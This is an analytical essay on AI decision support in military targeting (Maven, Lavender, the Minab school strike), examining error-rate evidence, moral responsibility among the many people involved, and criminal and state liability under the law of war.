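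Looser rules on strikes are a strong rival explanation for the rise. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions on strikes. Before that, the military needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the new rules let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that he thought the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties.

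The pattern of strikes under later presidents also points to policy. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 American strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's four years. The number fell under Biden while Maven spread through the US military. It has since risen, to at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

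A better analysis would split the earlier period at March 2017. If harm per strike jumped in March and stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause, while a jump in December would make Maven a more plausible cause. But the period between the two changes lasted only nine months and probably had too few strikes for a clear answer.

The two causes may have worked together. Looser rules let commanders act on less certain targets, and software that searches more video can find more such targets. Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he thinks it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

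The 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, in which Barakat lost an arm, is one of the few strikes in which Maven's role is publicly known. According to Shabibi, most American surveillance was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away, when the software detected the vehicle. The ground commander would probably not have attacked it otherwise. Had the vehicle carried fighters, the detection might have saved American lives. If Barakat's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection led to the deaths of two civilians.

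### What supporters offer as evidence

Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson, asked about the Somalia findings, said Maven's "superior technology" was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no error rates. Officials' public figures are mostly about speed and staffing, such as the 80% faster detections and the cell of 20 people that matched one of 2,000. The time saved could reduce errors if commanders spent it on checking. The 90% reported for Lavender does measure accuracy, but it came without a figure for the analysts' previous work.

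Even a small error rate would matter at the current scale. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Each percentage point in the error rate would therefore affect about 135 strikes.

### What a fair comparison would need

An army could approximate, though not replicate, the MASAI trial without experimenting on real targets. It could collect old cases in which later evidence established what the target was, then randomly assign some teams to judge them with the software and others without it. The cases would have to include objects that the army decided not to strike, or the test could not measure missed targets. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, the army would need roughly 430 judgements from each set of teams, which is feasible in an exercise.

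The teams with software should do the test twice, once with the same number of cases as the other teams and once with as many as they would handle in a real campaign. Comparing the results would show how much accuracy they lose when they work faster.

An exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of war, so the army would also need to follow up real strikes. It could introduce the software in different units at different times and compare units that have it with units still waiting, under the same rules for approving strikes. Independent investigators would have to determine who was killed, because counts can differ widely, and an error rate based on low official figures would look excellent whether or not the software worked. In 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows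 the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). By mid-2026, the official figure was six and the upper estimate was 170, according to the Guardian, as cited in Al Jazeera's report on a strike in Jamame (2026).

No army appears to have published a comparison of errors by teams with and without the software. Secrecy is part of the reason, but an army could publish the overall difference and keep secret the conditions in which a model fails. The British Home Office published detailed error rates for its police face searches even though criminals can read them. A more basic obstacle is that armies often lack the data. The Maven team long had no measured baseline for human analysts, and US Africa Command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Hudson also points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to commission an independent audit after grave civilian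 harm.

The comparison will probably get harder to make. If Maven supports almost every strike in a campaign, few strikes without it will be left to serve as a control group. Analysts may also lose some of their skill at working unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. If the effect is real, an army that first measures its analysts' unaided performance years after adopting the software will get too low a baseline, and the software will look better than it is.

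## Moral responsibility when many people and a machine contribute

Even if AI support reduces the number of mistaken strikes, those that remain will leave survivors who want to know who is to blame. This is hard to answer partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish the duties that come with a role, the causal contribution someone makes to an outcome, legal liability, and moral responsibility. Someone or something can be responsible in one sense but not another. A wrong database entry helped to cause the strike on the school in Minab, but it makes no sense to blame the entry, and a person who contributed to a harm may not deserve blame for it either.

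### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what harm might follow or be at fault for not knowing. For example, an officer who skips the briefing on a model's failures in snow cannot excuse a mistaken strike in snow by saying he did not know the software was unreliable, because he chose to miss the briefing that would have told him.

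In AI-assisted targeting, control and knowledge are often in different hands.

| Person | What they control | What they may not know | What could make them blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | The label on each image | What the model is for | Guessing in order to finish sooner |
| Supplier | Training, testing and display | Where the army will use the model | Hiding a known weakness |
| Officer who sets the threshold | How many weak matches go forward | Which of the added names are wrong | Lowering it to meet a quota |
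| Record-keeper | Whether the file is current | That anyone is planning a strike | Ignoring a colleague's correction |
| Reviewer | Whether this recommendation goes forward | How the model produced it | Approving it without looking at the evidence |
| Commander | Whether to strike, and how much time and staff the checks get | The details of each file | Dismissing a warning that the records are old |

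The commander who decides on a strike may know very little about the model involved, and the people who know it best usually have no say in the decision. They have to trust each other, and reasonable trust can be a good excuse for a mistake. The air-defence officer on the USS Vincennes had some reason to trust his crewmates' reports, but he could have checked them on his own console. The commanders who reportedly set aside warnings about old records before the Minab strike had a weaker excuse.

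A person who approves a system's recommendations can know that some are wrong without knowing which ones. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved names from Lavender could not tell which were mistakes, but the army had estimated the error rate at 10% from its own sample. An officer who approved 100 such names without further checks could therefore expect about ten to be wrong. He could still offer a justification, for example that the strikes would save more lives than they took, but he could not offer the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable.

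A person's blame does not shrink just because others are also to blame. If two reviewers each approve a target without looking at the evidence, the second reviewer's carelessness does not halve the first's fault, because either could have stopped the strike. Compensation is divided, since the payments have to add up to the loss. But someone is less to blame if others deceived him, took away his control or gave him good reason to rely on their work.

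### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. The best known is the problem of "many hands", which arises because the people whose actions most directly lead to a harm are often not the people who made the important decisions. Machine learning makes this worse because developers often build on models and tools from other companies and may never meet the people who made them.

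Sometimes the only difficulty is that nobody can find out who did what. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq, cannot learn whether software helped choose the target, but one or more people may well be at fault. Better records would help, and Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the records are complete and show only small lapses. Imagine that a wrongful strike requires four lapses: an outdated file, a missed warning, a hasty review and a commander who asks no questions. If each happens in one strike out of ten, independently of the others, all four will coincide in one strike out of 10,000. Across the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, that would be about one wrongful strike. Each person could truthfully say that their lapse was common and usually harmless.

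Now suppose that rushed planning doubles the rate of each lapse to one in five strikes. All four lapses will then coincide 16 times as often, causing about 22 wrongful strikes. No individual lapse is much worse than before, but whoever set the pace greatly increased the danger, and could have foreseen this without knowing anything about a particular target. An inquiry that looked only at the people who handled the file would miss the most serious fault.

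Organisations can also shield people from blame by keeping them ignorant. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open and capsized, and nearly 200 people died. Ferries had sailed with open doors before. Prosecutors charged seven people with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, partly because communication in the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the defendants knew about the earlier incidents. Not knowing is a weak moral excuse for any manager whose job was to make sure that such reports got through. The same applies to whoever was in charge of the unconnected databases behind the Minab strike.

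Nissenbaum's other barriers include treating errors as "bugs" that nobody could have prevented, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say the errors were expected if it reaches that figure, and call the shortfall a bug if it doesn't. Either way, they avoid the question of whether they should have released it. A supplier can also limit its duties by contract, as Palantir reportedly did with data quality in Maven. That may be a fair division of work, but if a supplier knew that users expected its software to catch old records and didn't correct them, it would share the blame whatever the contract said.

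### Is there a responsibility gap?

Blame can be hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm, and some philosophers have argued that with certain machines there may be nobody to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a manufacturer or operator is normally responsible for a machine because they can predict what it will do. If a machine learns and changes its own behaviour, neither can predict it, so blaming them would be unfair. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with harms for which nobody is responsible. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents this as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

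In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war by asking who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The designers made the weapon to act independently, so they did not choose the attack. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow accepts that an army could insist on blaming the officer who sent the weapon, but only by sometimes holding officers responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

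Both arguments are weaker for a recommendation that a human approved. Matthias's depends on unpredictability, but the models in Maven do not seem to rewrite themselves during a mission. Developers retrain them and release new versions, which an army can test. Testing can predict roughly how many mistakes a model will make in familiar conditions, though not each mistake. Sparrow considers the designer, the officer and the machine, but decision support also involves the person who approved the recommendation. If that person could see that a flagged man was unarmed, as the guard in Wood and Rebera's example could, there is no responsibility gap.

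Designers may also be morally responsible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at a US Army staff school, adapt the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In their version, you design the AI model that chooses the track. They argue that designing the model instead of pulling the lever does not free you from responsibility for who dies. This seems right when the designers could foresee the kind of choice the model would face. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that an army later uses for targeting without telling its developers.

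Responsibility is harder to assign when the reviewer had no real chance to check the recommendation. An analyst with 72 seconds and only a score has the formal power to refuse, but no reason to refuse this recommendation rather than the next one, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on the analyst. Usually, somebody had already decided that 72 seconds was enough or that a second source was unnecessary. If that person knew or should have known how little the review could catch, the blame belongs with them.

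A real gap exists only if everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the error. The labels must have been good, the tests realistic, the records current and the review long enough. This can happen, but honest mistakes also happen when soldiers work without AI. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses this point to argue that gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the ones armies already have. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that people should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. Bo also argues that, since an error may come from a chain of human and machine faults, human and machine errors cannot be neatly compared and accountability should cover the whole system. Bo's view is more useful for decision support because Heller's comparison covers mainly the soldier and the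 weapon, and many of the faults described so far happened earlier.

Others, including the philosophers Daniel Tigard, Johannes Himmelreich and Peter Königs, deny that there is a gap or that it matters. Schulzke gives a military reason in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that armies already have a chain of command that distributes responsibility and can use it for autonomous robots too. This works fairly well for a reviewer and a commander, but less well for labellers and suppliers, who are often civilians outside the chain. It also depends on senior officers being willing to examine their own decisions.

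Whether a responsibility gap would matter depends on what blame is for. If software cut wrongful deaths from 100 to 20, but nobody was at fault for ten of the 20, most people at risk would probably prefer the software. Sparrow's position implies that fewer deaths would not be enough, because using a weapon nobody can answer for fails to respect the people it kills. A critic can reply that an army can apologise, explain and compensate without finding a culprit. That reply is persuasive only if the army does those things. Al-Rawi's family got no explanation and say they got no compensation.

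For this reason, it helps to divide the gap into parts, as some philosophers now do. They distinguish four problems:

- a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame
- a moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain or justify their own part in what happened
- a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation from officials
- an active responsibility gap, where people do not recognise or take on the duty to prevent harm.

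Decision support seems to produce few clear culpability gaps, but there are plausible examples of the other gaps. A reviewer who accepts an unexplained score may be unable to justify the choice to anyone. Central Command could not tell reporters whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death. The confusion before Minab over who should check for old data is an example of the last kind of gap. Someone has to assign that duty before the strike to a person with the time and information to carry it out, since finding a culprit afterwards would not fix the problem.

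### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

The reviewer is easy to blame because the log records their name next to the approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest the failure takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the organisation and the technology.

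One way to tell fair blame from a crumple zone is to ask how many careful reviewers would have caught the same error. Suppose half of an army's reviewers are careful and half are careless, and that careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors visible in an image while careless ones catch 20%. A reviewer who misses such an error has an 80% chance of being careless. But careful reviewers might catch only 10% of errors in old records that the image does not contradict, and careless ones 5%. Missing one of those errors raises the chance that the reviewer is careless only from 50% to 51%, so it is almost no evidence of fault, although the consequences may be just as terrible.

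An army could estimate how often reviewers catch errors by testing them on cases with known errors. Without such estimates, investigators will tend to judge the reviewer with hindsight. Because they now know that the building in Minab was a school, they may assume that anyone who missed this was careless.

An overworked reviewer still bears some responsibility. The officer B., who spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's names, did not set the threshold or the pace, but he knew how little he was checking. Someone in that position may have a duty to say that the review is not a real one, or to refuse to sign. How much we can expect of them depends on the consequences of refusing, which could be severe for a junior officer in wartime.

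The opposite danger is that the people in charge use "the AI did it" as an excuse. Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is the computer as scapegoat. According to Cooper and colleagues, she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. The comparison is imperfect because software, unlike a bullet, selects and ranks targets. Still, somebody chose to use the software and decided how far to rely on it. Cooper and colleagues also warn that phrases such as "accountable algorithms" draw attention to the technology and away from the people who build and operate it.

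Both mistakes can follow from the same strike if an official tells the public that the software failed while an internal inquiry disciplines an analyst. Either way, the commander who set the workload is overlooked. Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgement as a finite resource. A commander who asks a team for 1,000 decisions an hour is using up that resource and should expect worse judgement by the end of the day. Ringquist and Thompson describe a slower loss, in which officers who repeatedly defer to AI lose the practical wisdom they would need to overrule it. An army that lets this happen is partly responsible for the officers' lack of skill.

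### Measuring a reviewer's causal share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The person's share is

causal share = H(outcome | recommendation) / H(outcome)

The lower term is how uncertain an outsider would be about the final decision before seeing the recommendation. The upper term is how uncertain the outsider would still be after seeing it. For two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q,

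H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Suppose the software recommends a strike in half of all cases and no strike in the rest, and the reviewer overrides each kind of recommendation 10% of the time (q = 0.1). The final decisions are still evenly split, so the denominator is 1. The numerator, and therefore the reviewer's share, is about 0.47. A reviewer who always agrees has a share of 0, because the recommendation alone then determines the decision.

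Most targeting software does not divide people evenly between those it recommends and those it doesn't. If it picks out 100 people from 1,000, and the reviewer rejects ten of them but cannot add anyone, the reviewer's causal share is only about 0.11. But if those ten were the only mistakes on the list, the reviewer caught every one, so a small causal share can include very valuable work.

In Douer and Meyer's model, the person's best share of responsibility falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and both weigh the two kinds of error the same way, the share drops below 20%. If the person and machine are about equally good, the share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor. The share rises if the designers set the machine's threshold for priorities that differ from the person's,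 since the person then has a reason to disagree with an otherwise superior machine.

People do not always use a decision aid optimally. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants sorted items into intact and defective with help from a system more than twice as sensitive as they were. The best possible use of the system would have given them a causal share of 12%, but their actual share was 43%. They overestimated their own ability and did worse than they could have. An army should therefore not treat a higher causal share as proof of better review. Participants judged their own contribution fairly accurately, so a reviewer who feels unimportant in such a system may be right.

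Douer and Meyer warn that calling people responsible when the system leaves them little influence can expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame. This is a fair warning against creating crumple zones. But a low share does not by itself show that someone deserves little blame, because the formula ignores what the person could and should have done. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a share of 0, as does one who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all correct, while a reviewer who ignores the evidence and decides by tossing a coin has a share of 1.

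The measure also averages over many decisions, while blame is often about one. Another measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss but find unsuitable for designing systems, looks at a single event. It gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If a strike needs approval from all three reviewers, any one of them can stop it, so N is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. Even a reviewer who approves everything scores 1, although the averaged measure gives that reviewer a share of 0.

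If two of three votes are enough and all three reviewers approve, one reviewer would have to switch sides before any other reviewer's vote mattered, so N is 1 and each reviewer scores one half. It would be odd to conclude that each is only half as much to blame because the other two were careless too. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who build on this kind of measure to study people's intuitions, point out that being causally responsible for an outcome does not automatically make someone blameworthy. A marksman may cause a death and still have acted reasonably if the person shot was about to endanger others.

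### Whom people blame

Experiments on public opinion can show whether people tend to excuse those who rely on AI, though they cannot settle who deserves blame. The results so far depend heavily on the situation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people judged a harm that involved a human, an AI and the AI's developer. On average, they rated the developer's causal role at 71, the AI's at 64 and the human's at 62. They also blamed the developer more than the human (62) or the AI (59), and thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm.

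These participants saw the AI as the most necessary to the outcome but blamed it least. They rated the likelihood of the same harm at 21 without the AI, 28 without the developer and 58 without the human. This fits the view that blame also depends on knowledge. However, these results are averages, and ratings of the three parties changed considerably between the two versions of the scenario.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) analyses interviews and comments in which people who saw an AI behave badly often blamed the user for not understanding its limits or not switching it off. Some blamed the programmer, but experienced users frequently blamed the user for giving poor instructions. A reviewer could face the same reaction from colleagues who know the software well and assume they would have noticed the mistake themselves.

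Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured punishment with real money. Some participants made selfish or generous choices after advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice, and others could then pay to punish them. Compared with no advice, people punished selfish choices less if the advice had encouraged selfishness and more if it had encouraged generosity. They saw selfish deciders as more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them differently. Advice to be selfish was therefore a partial excuse, whether it came from an AI or a person. The deciders knew that their choices were selfish, though, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong target may believe that it is right.

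Studies of shared driving, in which both the person and the machine can make a mistake, come closer to that situation, but their results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, summarises one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. None of these experiments asked about a reviewer who had approved a wrong target. A useful experiment would keep the error the same but vary whether the reviewer had 20 seconds or an hour, and whether a commander had ignored a warning. If people blamed the reviewer equally in every version, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

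## Responsibility for wrongful strikes under the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, treats a person's criminal guilt and a state's duty to compensate as separate questions. A reviewer whom the public blames for a wrongful strike may have committed no crime, and a state may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The US has not ratified it, but Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, explains that its core rules on precautions still bind the US as customary law, meaning rules that states have come to accept as binding through practice.

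### Duties before an attack

Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at military objectives. A school is a civilian object unless somebody is using it for military purposes. A model that mislabels a civilian truck as a launcher can lead attackers to strike a civilian object.

Attackers must presume that a person or building is civilian if there is doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has described this as a legal duty since a 2023 update. The law sets no numerical limit on doubt, so a commander cannot decide from a score alone whether the presumption applies. In the earlier example of an armed group, lowering the threshold produced a list with a precision of 49%, but only 7% of the added names were correct. The presumption protects each person separately, so the list's overall precision does not justify attacking someone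 near the bottom of it.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Kumar describes this as a standard of diligence, not a duty to do everything imaginable. What is feasible depends on rank. A senior commander can order new satellite images when a junior analyst may be unable to, so the duty can extend far up the chain of command. Software could make the duty stricter, because an army will struggle to argue that it had no time to compare a target's record with public maps if a program can do it in seconds.

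Finally, the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Suppose a strike would kill all ten people in a building. If it is a command post, two of them are civilians, and if it is not, all ten are. At 90% confidence that it is a command post, the attacker should expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 civilian deaths. At 60% confidence, the figure is 5.2 and the expected military advantage is a third lower. An overconfident model therefore distorts both sides of the comparison. (At 60%, the presumption of civilian status should probably stop the attack before anyone gets as far as weighing the harm.)

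### The state's responsibility

A claimant against a state must show that the act was the state's own and that it broke one of the state's obligations. The acts of a state's armed forces count as its own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The claimant does not have to identify the officer at fault or prove that anyone meant to harm civilians, so the problem of many hands matters much less here. If an army's labeller, record-keeper and reviewer each made a small mistake, all three mistakes are attributed to the state. The state cannot shift responsibility to the software, because its own forces chose to use it.

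Fault still matters indirectly, because a state breaks the duty to verify only if its forces left out a feasible check. If they made every feasible check and still hit a school, the state could argue that it broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether such a reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. Whether it was reasonable to rely on a machine would then depend on how the army tested it, what error rate it expected, and whether it told reviewers about known weaknesses. Missing logs mostly hurt the claimant, who has to show what the army failed to do.

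A state that has broken the law of war owes full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation. Reparation is hard to obtain because national courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld that immunity even for serious violations of the law of war. The US often makes *ex gratia* payments to victims, without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet the international standard for reparation.

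### Individual criminal guilt

A prosecutor must prove that a particular person carried out or contributed to an unlawful attack with a guilty state of mind. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo explains that a war crime of this kind requires either a wilful attack on civilians or civilian objects, or an indiscriminate attack, such as one not properly aimed at a military objective. Failing to take precautions violates the law of war but is not in itself a war crime, though it can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

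An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, because someone who sincerely believes that a civilian truck is a launcher does not intend to attack civilians. The law judges people on the information they had at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless destruction of property in northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to advance. The Law of War Manual holds that poor military judgement alone does not breach the duty to take precautions.

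Both the defense and the prosecution can use a machine's recommendation as evidence. A reviewer could cite a 95% score to support a claim of honest belief that the target was military. But if the reviewer had been briefed on the model's failures in snow and the image was snowy, a prosecutor could use the same score to show that the reviewer knew of the danger and went ahead.

The main dispute is whether recklessness is enough. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would notice. Kumar collects the authorities who say recklessness is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines wilful conduct as intentional or reckless. The jurist Antonio Cassese wrote in 1999 that a court could convict someone who shelled a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, even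 if that person did not want them to die. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in *Delalić* (1998) and *Galić* (2003). *Galić* is the closer precedent because it concerned the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, whereas *Delalić* concerned prisoners in a camp. However, W.J. Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, spoke of a "high degree of recklessness", which suggests that ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

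Strong authorities also support the view that recklessness is not enough for criminal liability. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness. The US military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately". Kumar points out that this reading would not protect anyone from prosecution under international law, but it does make prosecution by the US unlikely.

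The dispute over whether a conviction requires intent or only recklessness is especially important for long lists of targets. Suppose a commander approves 200 targets with old records, and each has a 1% chance of being a civilian building. Each target is very probably military, so the commander does not intend to hit civilians. But the chance that at least one is civilian is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the law requires intent, the commander will probably escape conviction. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knowingly accepted a very likely mistake somewhere on the list. The defence would reply that each attack must be judged separately under the law and that no army can reduce the risk to zero. I think the prosecutor's argument is persuasive only if the commander could reasonably have removed much of the risk, for example by waiting a few days for new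 images.

American military law creates a further difficulty because the Uniform Code of Military Justice does not list specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use general offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, likens using these offences for targeting cases to forcing a square peg into a round hole. In 2015 American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military investigated and found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the strikes war crimes because it reserved that term for intentional acts, and it imposed minimal disciplinary measures.

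### The commander's responsibility for subordinates

A commander who orders an unlawful attack faces the same test of individual guilt as anyone else. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine for commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the subordinates
- the subordinates committed a crime
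- the commander knew about it, or had enough reason to know
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have it punished.

The Rome Statute holds a military commander responsible for subordinates' crimes that he or she "should have known" about, so the mental requirement can be lower than for the crimes themselves. But this doctrine requires an underlying crime. If an analyst honestly relied on a wrong AI recommendation, the analyst committed no crime, and the commander is not responsible under the doctrine. That could be true even if the commander set a pace of 72 seconds per decision and knew how little anyone could check in that time.

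In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to supervise a system as they supervise soldiers, and could be criminally liable for failing to control it, even if it was highly autonomous. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend the category of commander to developers, procurement officers, operators and other people in the chain of decisions.

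Their second proposal concerns people who take part in a crime together. It treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and holds liable anyone who knowingly relies on AI in a way that makes unlawful outcomes more likely. This standard would cover an officer who kept using a system after learning that it often mistook civil defence workers for fighters, even if the officer did not know which names were wrong.

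Both ideas put the duty to test and supervise on the people with the power to do it, but both have serious problems. Software has no intentions, so calling it a subordinate does not supply the guilty mind that the underlying crime requires. Many developers have no control over how an army uses their product. "More likely" also needs a comparison, because a more accurate system makes each strike less likely to be unlawful, but the total number of wrongful strikes can still rise if the army strikes more often. It is unclear whether an officer who relied on that system would be guilty. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so a change this large may have to come from states.

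### Bo's view, and the alternatives to new crimes

Bo instead attributes errors to the whole system of people and machines, which has points of control at every stage, including programming. She adds that states have not agreed on how accurate a system must be or how many errors are tolerable, so a court has no standard for judging a decision to deploy one. She concludes that the main parts of the legal framework for war crimes need rethinking.

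This account describes the facts better than one that sets human against machine, but criminal courts convict individuals, not systems. A prosecutor would still have to break the system's error down into the choices particular people made. Bo's approach is most useful for deciding how far back to investigate.

Strict liability, which makes a party answer for harm whether or not it was careless, may make it easier to compensate victims. Scharf and Bazzy cite work by Mia Swart and by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake in support of using it for military AI, but reject it themselves. The objection is strong in criminal law, because imprisoning people who did nothing wrong is unjust, but much weaker if the state only pays compensation. The state chose to use the system and gains from its speed, so it seems fair that the state should bear the cost of errors instead of the victims' families. A family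 would need to prove that the strike happened and that the dead were civilians, but not how a secret model worked. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's relatives might have received compensation under this rule even though Central Command could not tell reporters whether AI had played a part.

A rule of automatic payment could also give states a reason to deny more civilian deaths, since they would have to pay for each one they admitted. A rich state might come to treat the payments as a routine expense. Independent investigation would reduce the first problem, and the second is a reason to keep criminal law alongside compensation.

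Others think existing law is good enough. The duties in attack bind people whatever tools they use, and the UN General Assembly affirmed in a 2024 resolution that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Even Scharf and Bazzy say no entirely new rules are necessary, only new interpretations of old ones. The argument is convincing about duties, since it is hard to think of a wrongful AI-assisted strike that would break no existing rule if someone had been careless. It is less convincing about proof, because a rule against reckless attacks has little effect if the army keeps no record of what the reviewer saw.

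### The law applied to Minab

The case against the US as a state looks strong. The school was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years. The US chose the day the war began, so its forces were not reacting to a sudden threat, and Kumar points out that the day, a Saturday, is a school day in Iran. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), concludes that approving a strike on such a site without current, verified intelligence is itself a violation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In April, more than 100 experts on international law, most with no official role in the matter, signed a statement saying that a violation was likely and that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

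The Pentagon had not published any findings when those judgements were made, and it still has not. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. That is a good reason for caution about individual guilt, which depends on what people knew, but it is a weaker defence of the state, because anyone who looked could have seen the wall, the playground and the website.

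| Route | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State | A visible school and a record that nobody corrected for years | The military's account of which checks were feasible |
| Individual | Reports that commanders set aside warnings about old records | Proof that a particular person knew of the risk to this building |
| Commander | Rushed planning and deep cuts to civilian-harm staff | A crime by a subordinate |

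Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's analysis, arguing that the failures were so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target could hardly deny that they intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. Her argument seems too strong for an analyst who never saw a recent image, because failing to look for one is negligence unless the analyst suspected what it would show. The argument is more plausible for a senior officer who read a warning that the record was old and approved the strike to save time.

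Maven's role affects legal responsibility less than one might expect. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left less room for checking, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that investigators can separate human error from the influence of systems that shape how people process intelligence. If both are right, relying on Maven was part of the failure to verify and does not excuse it.

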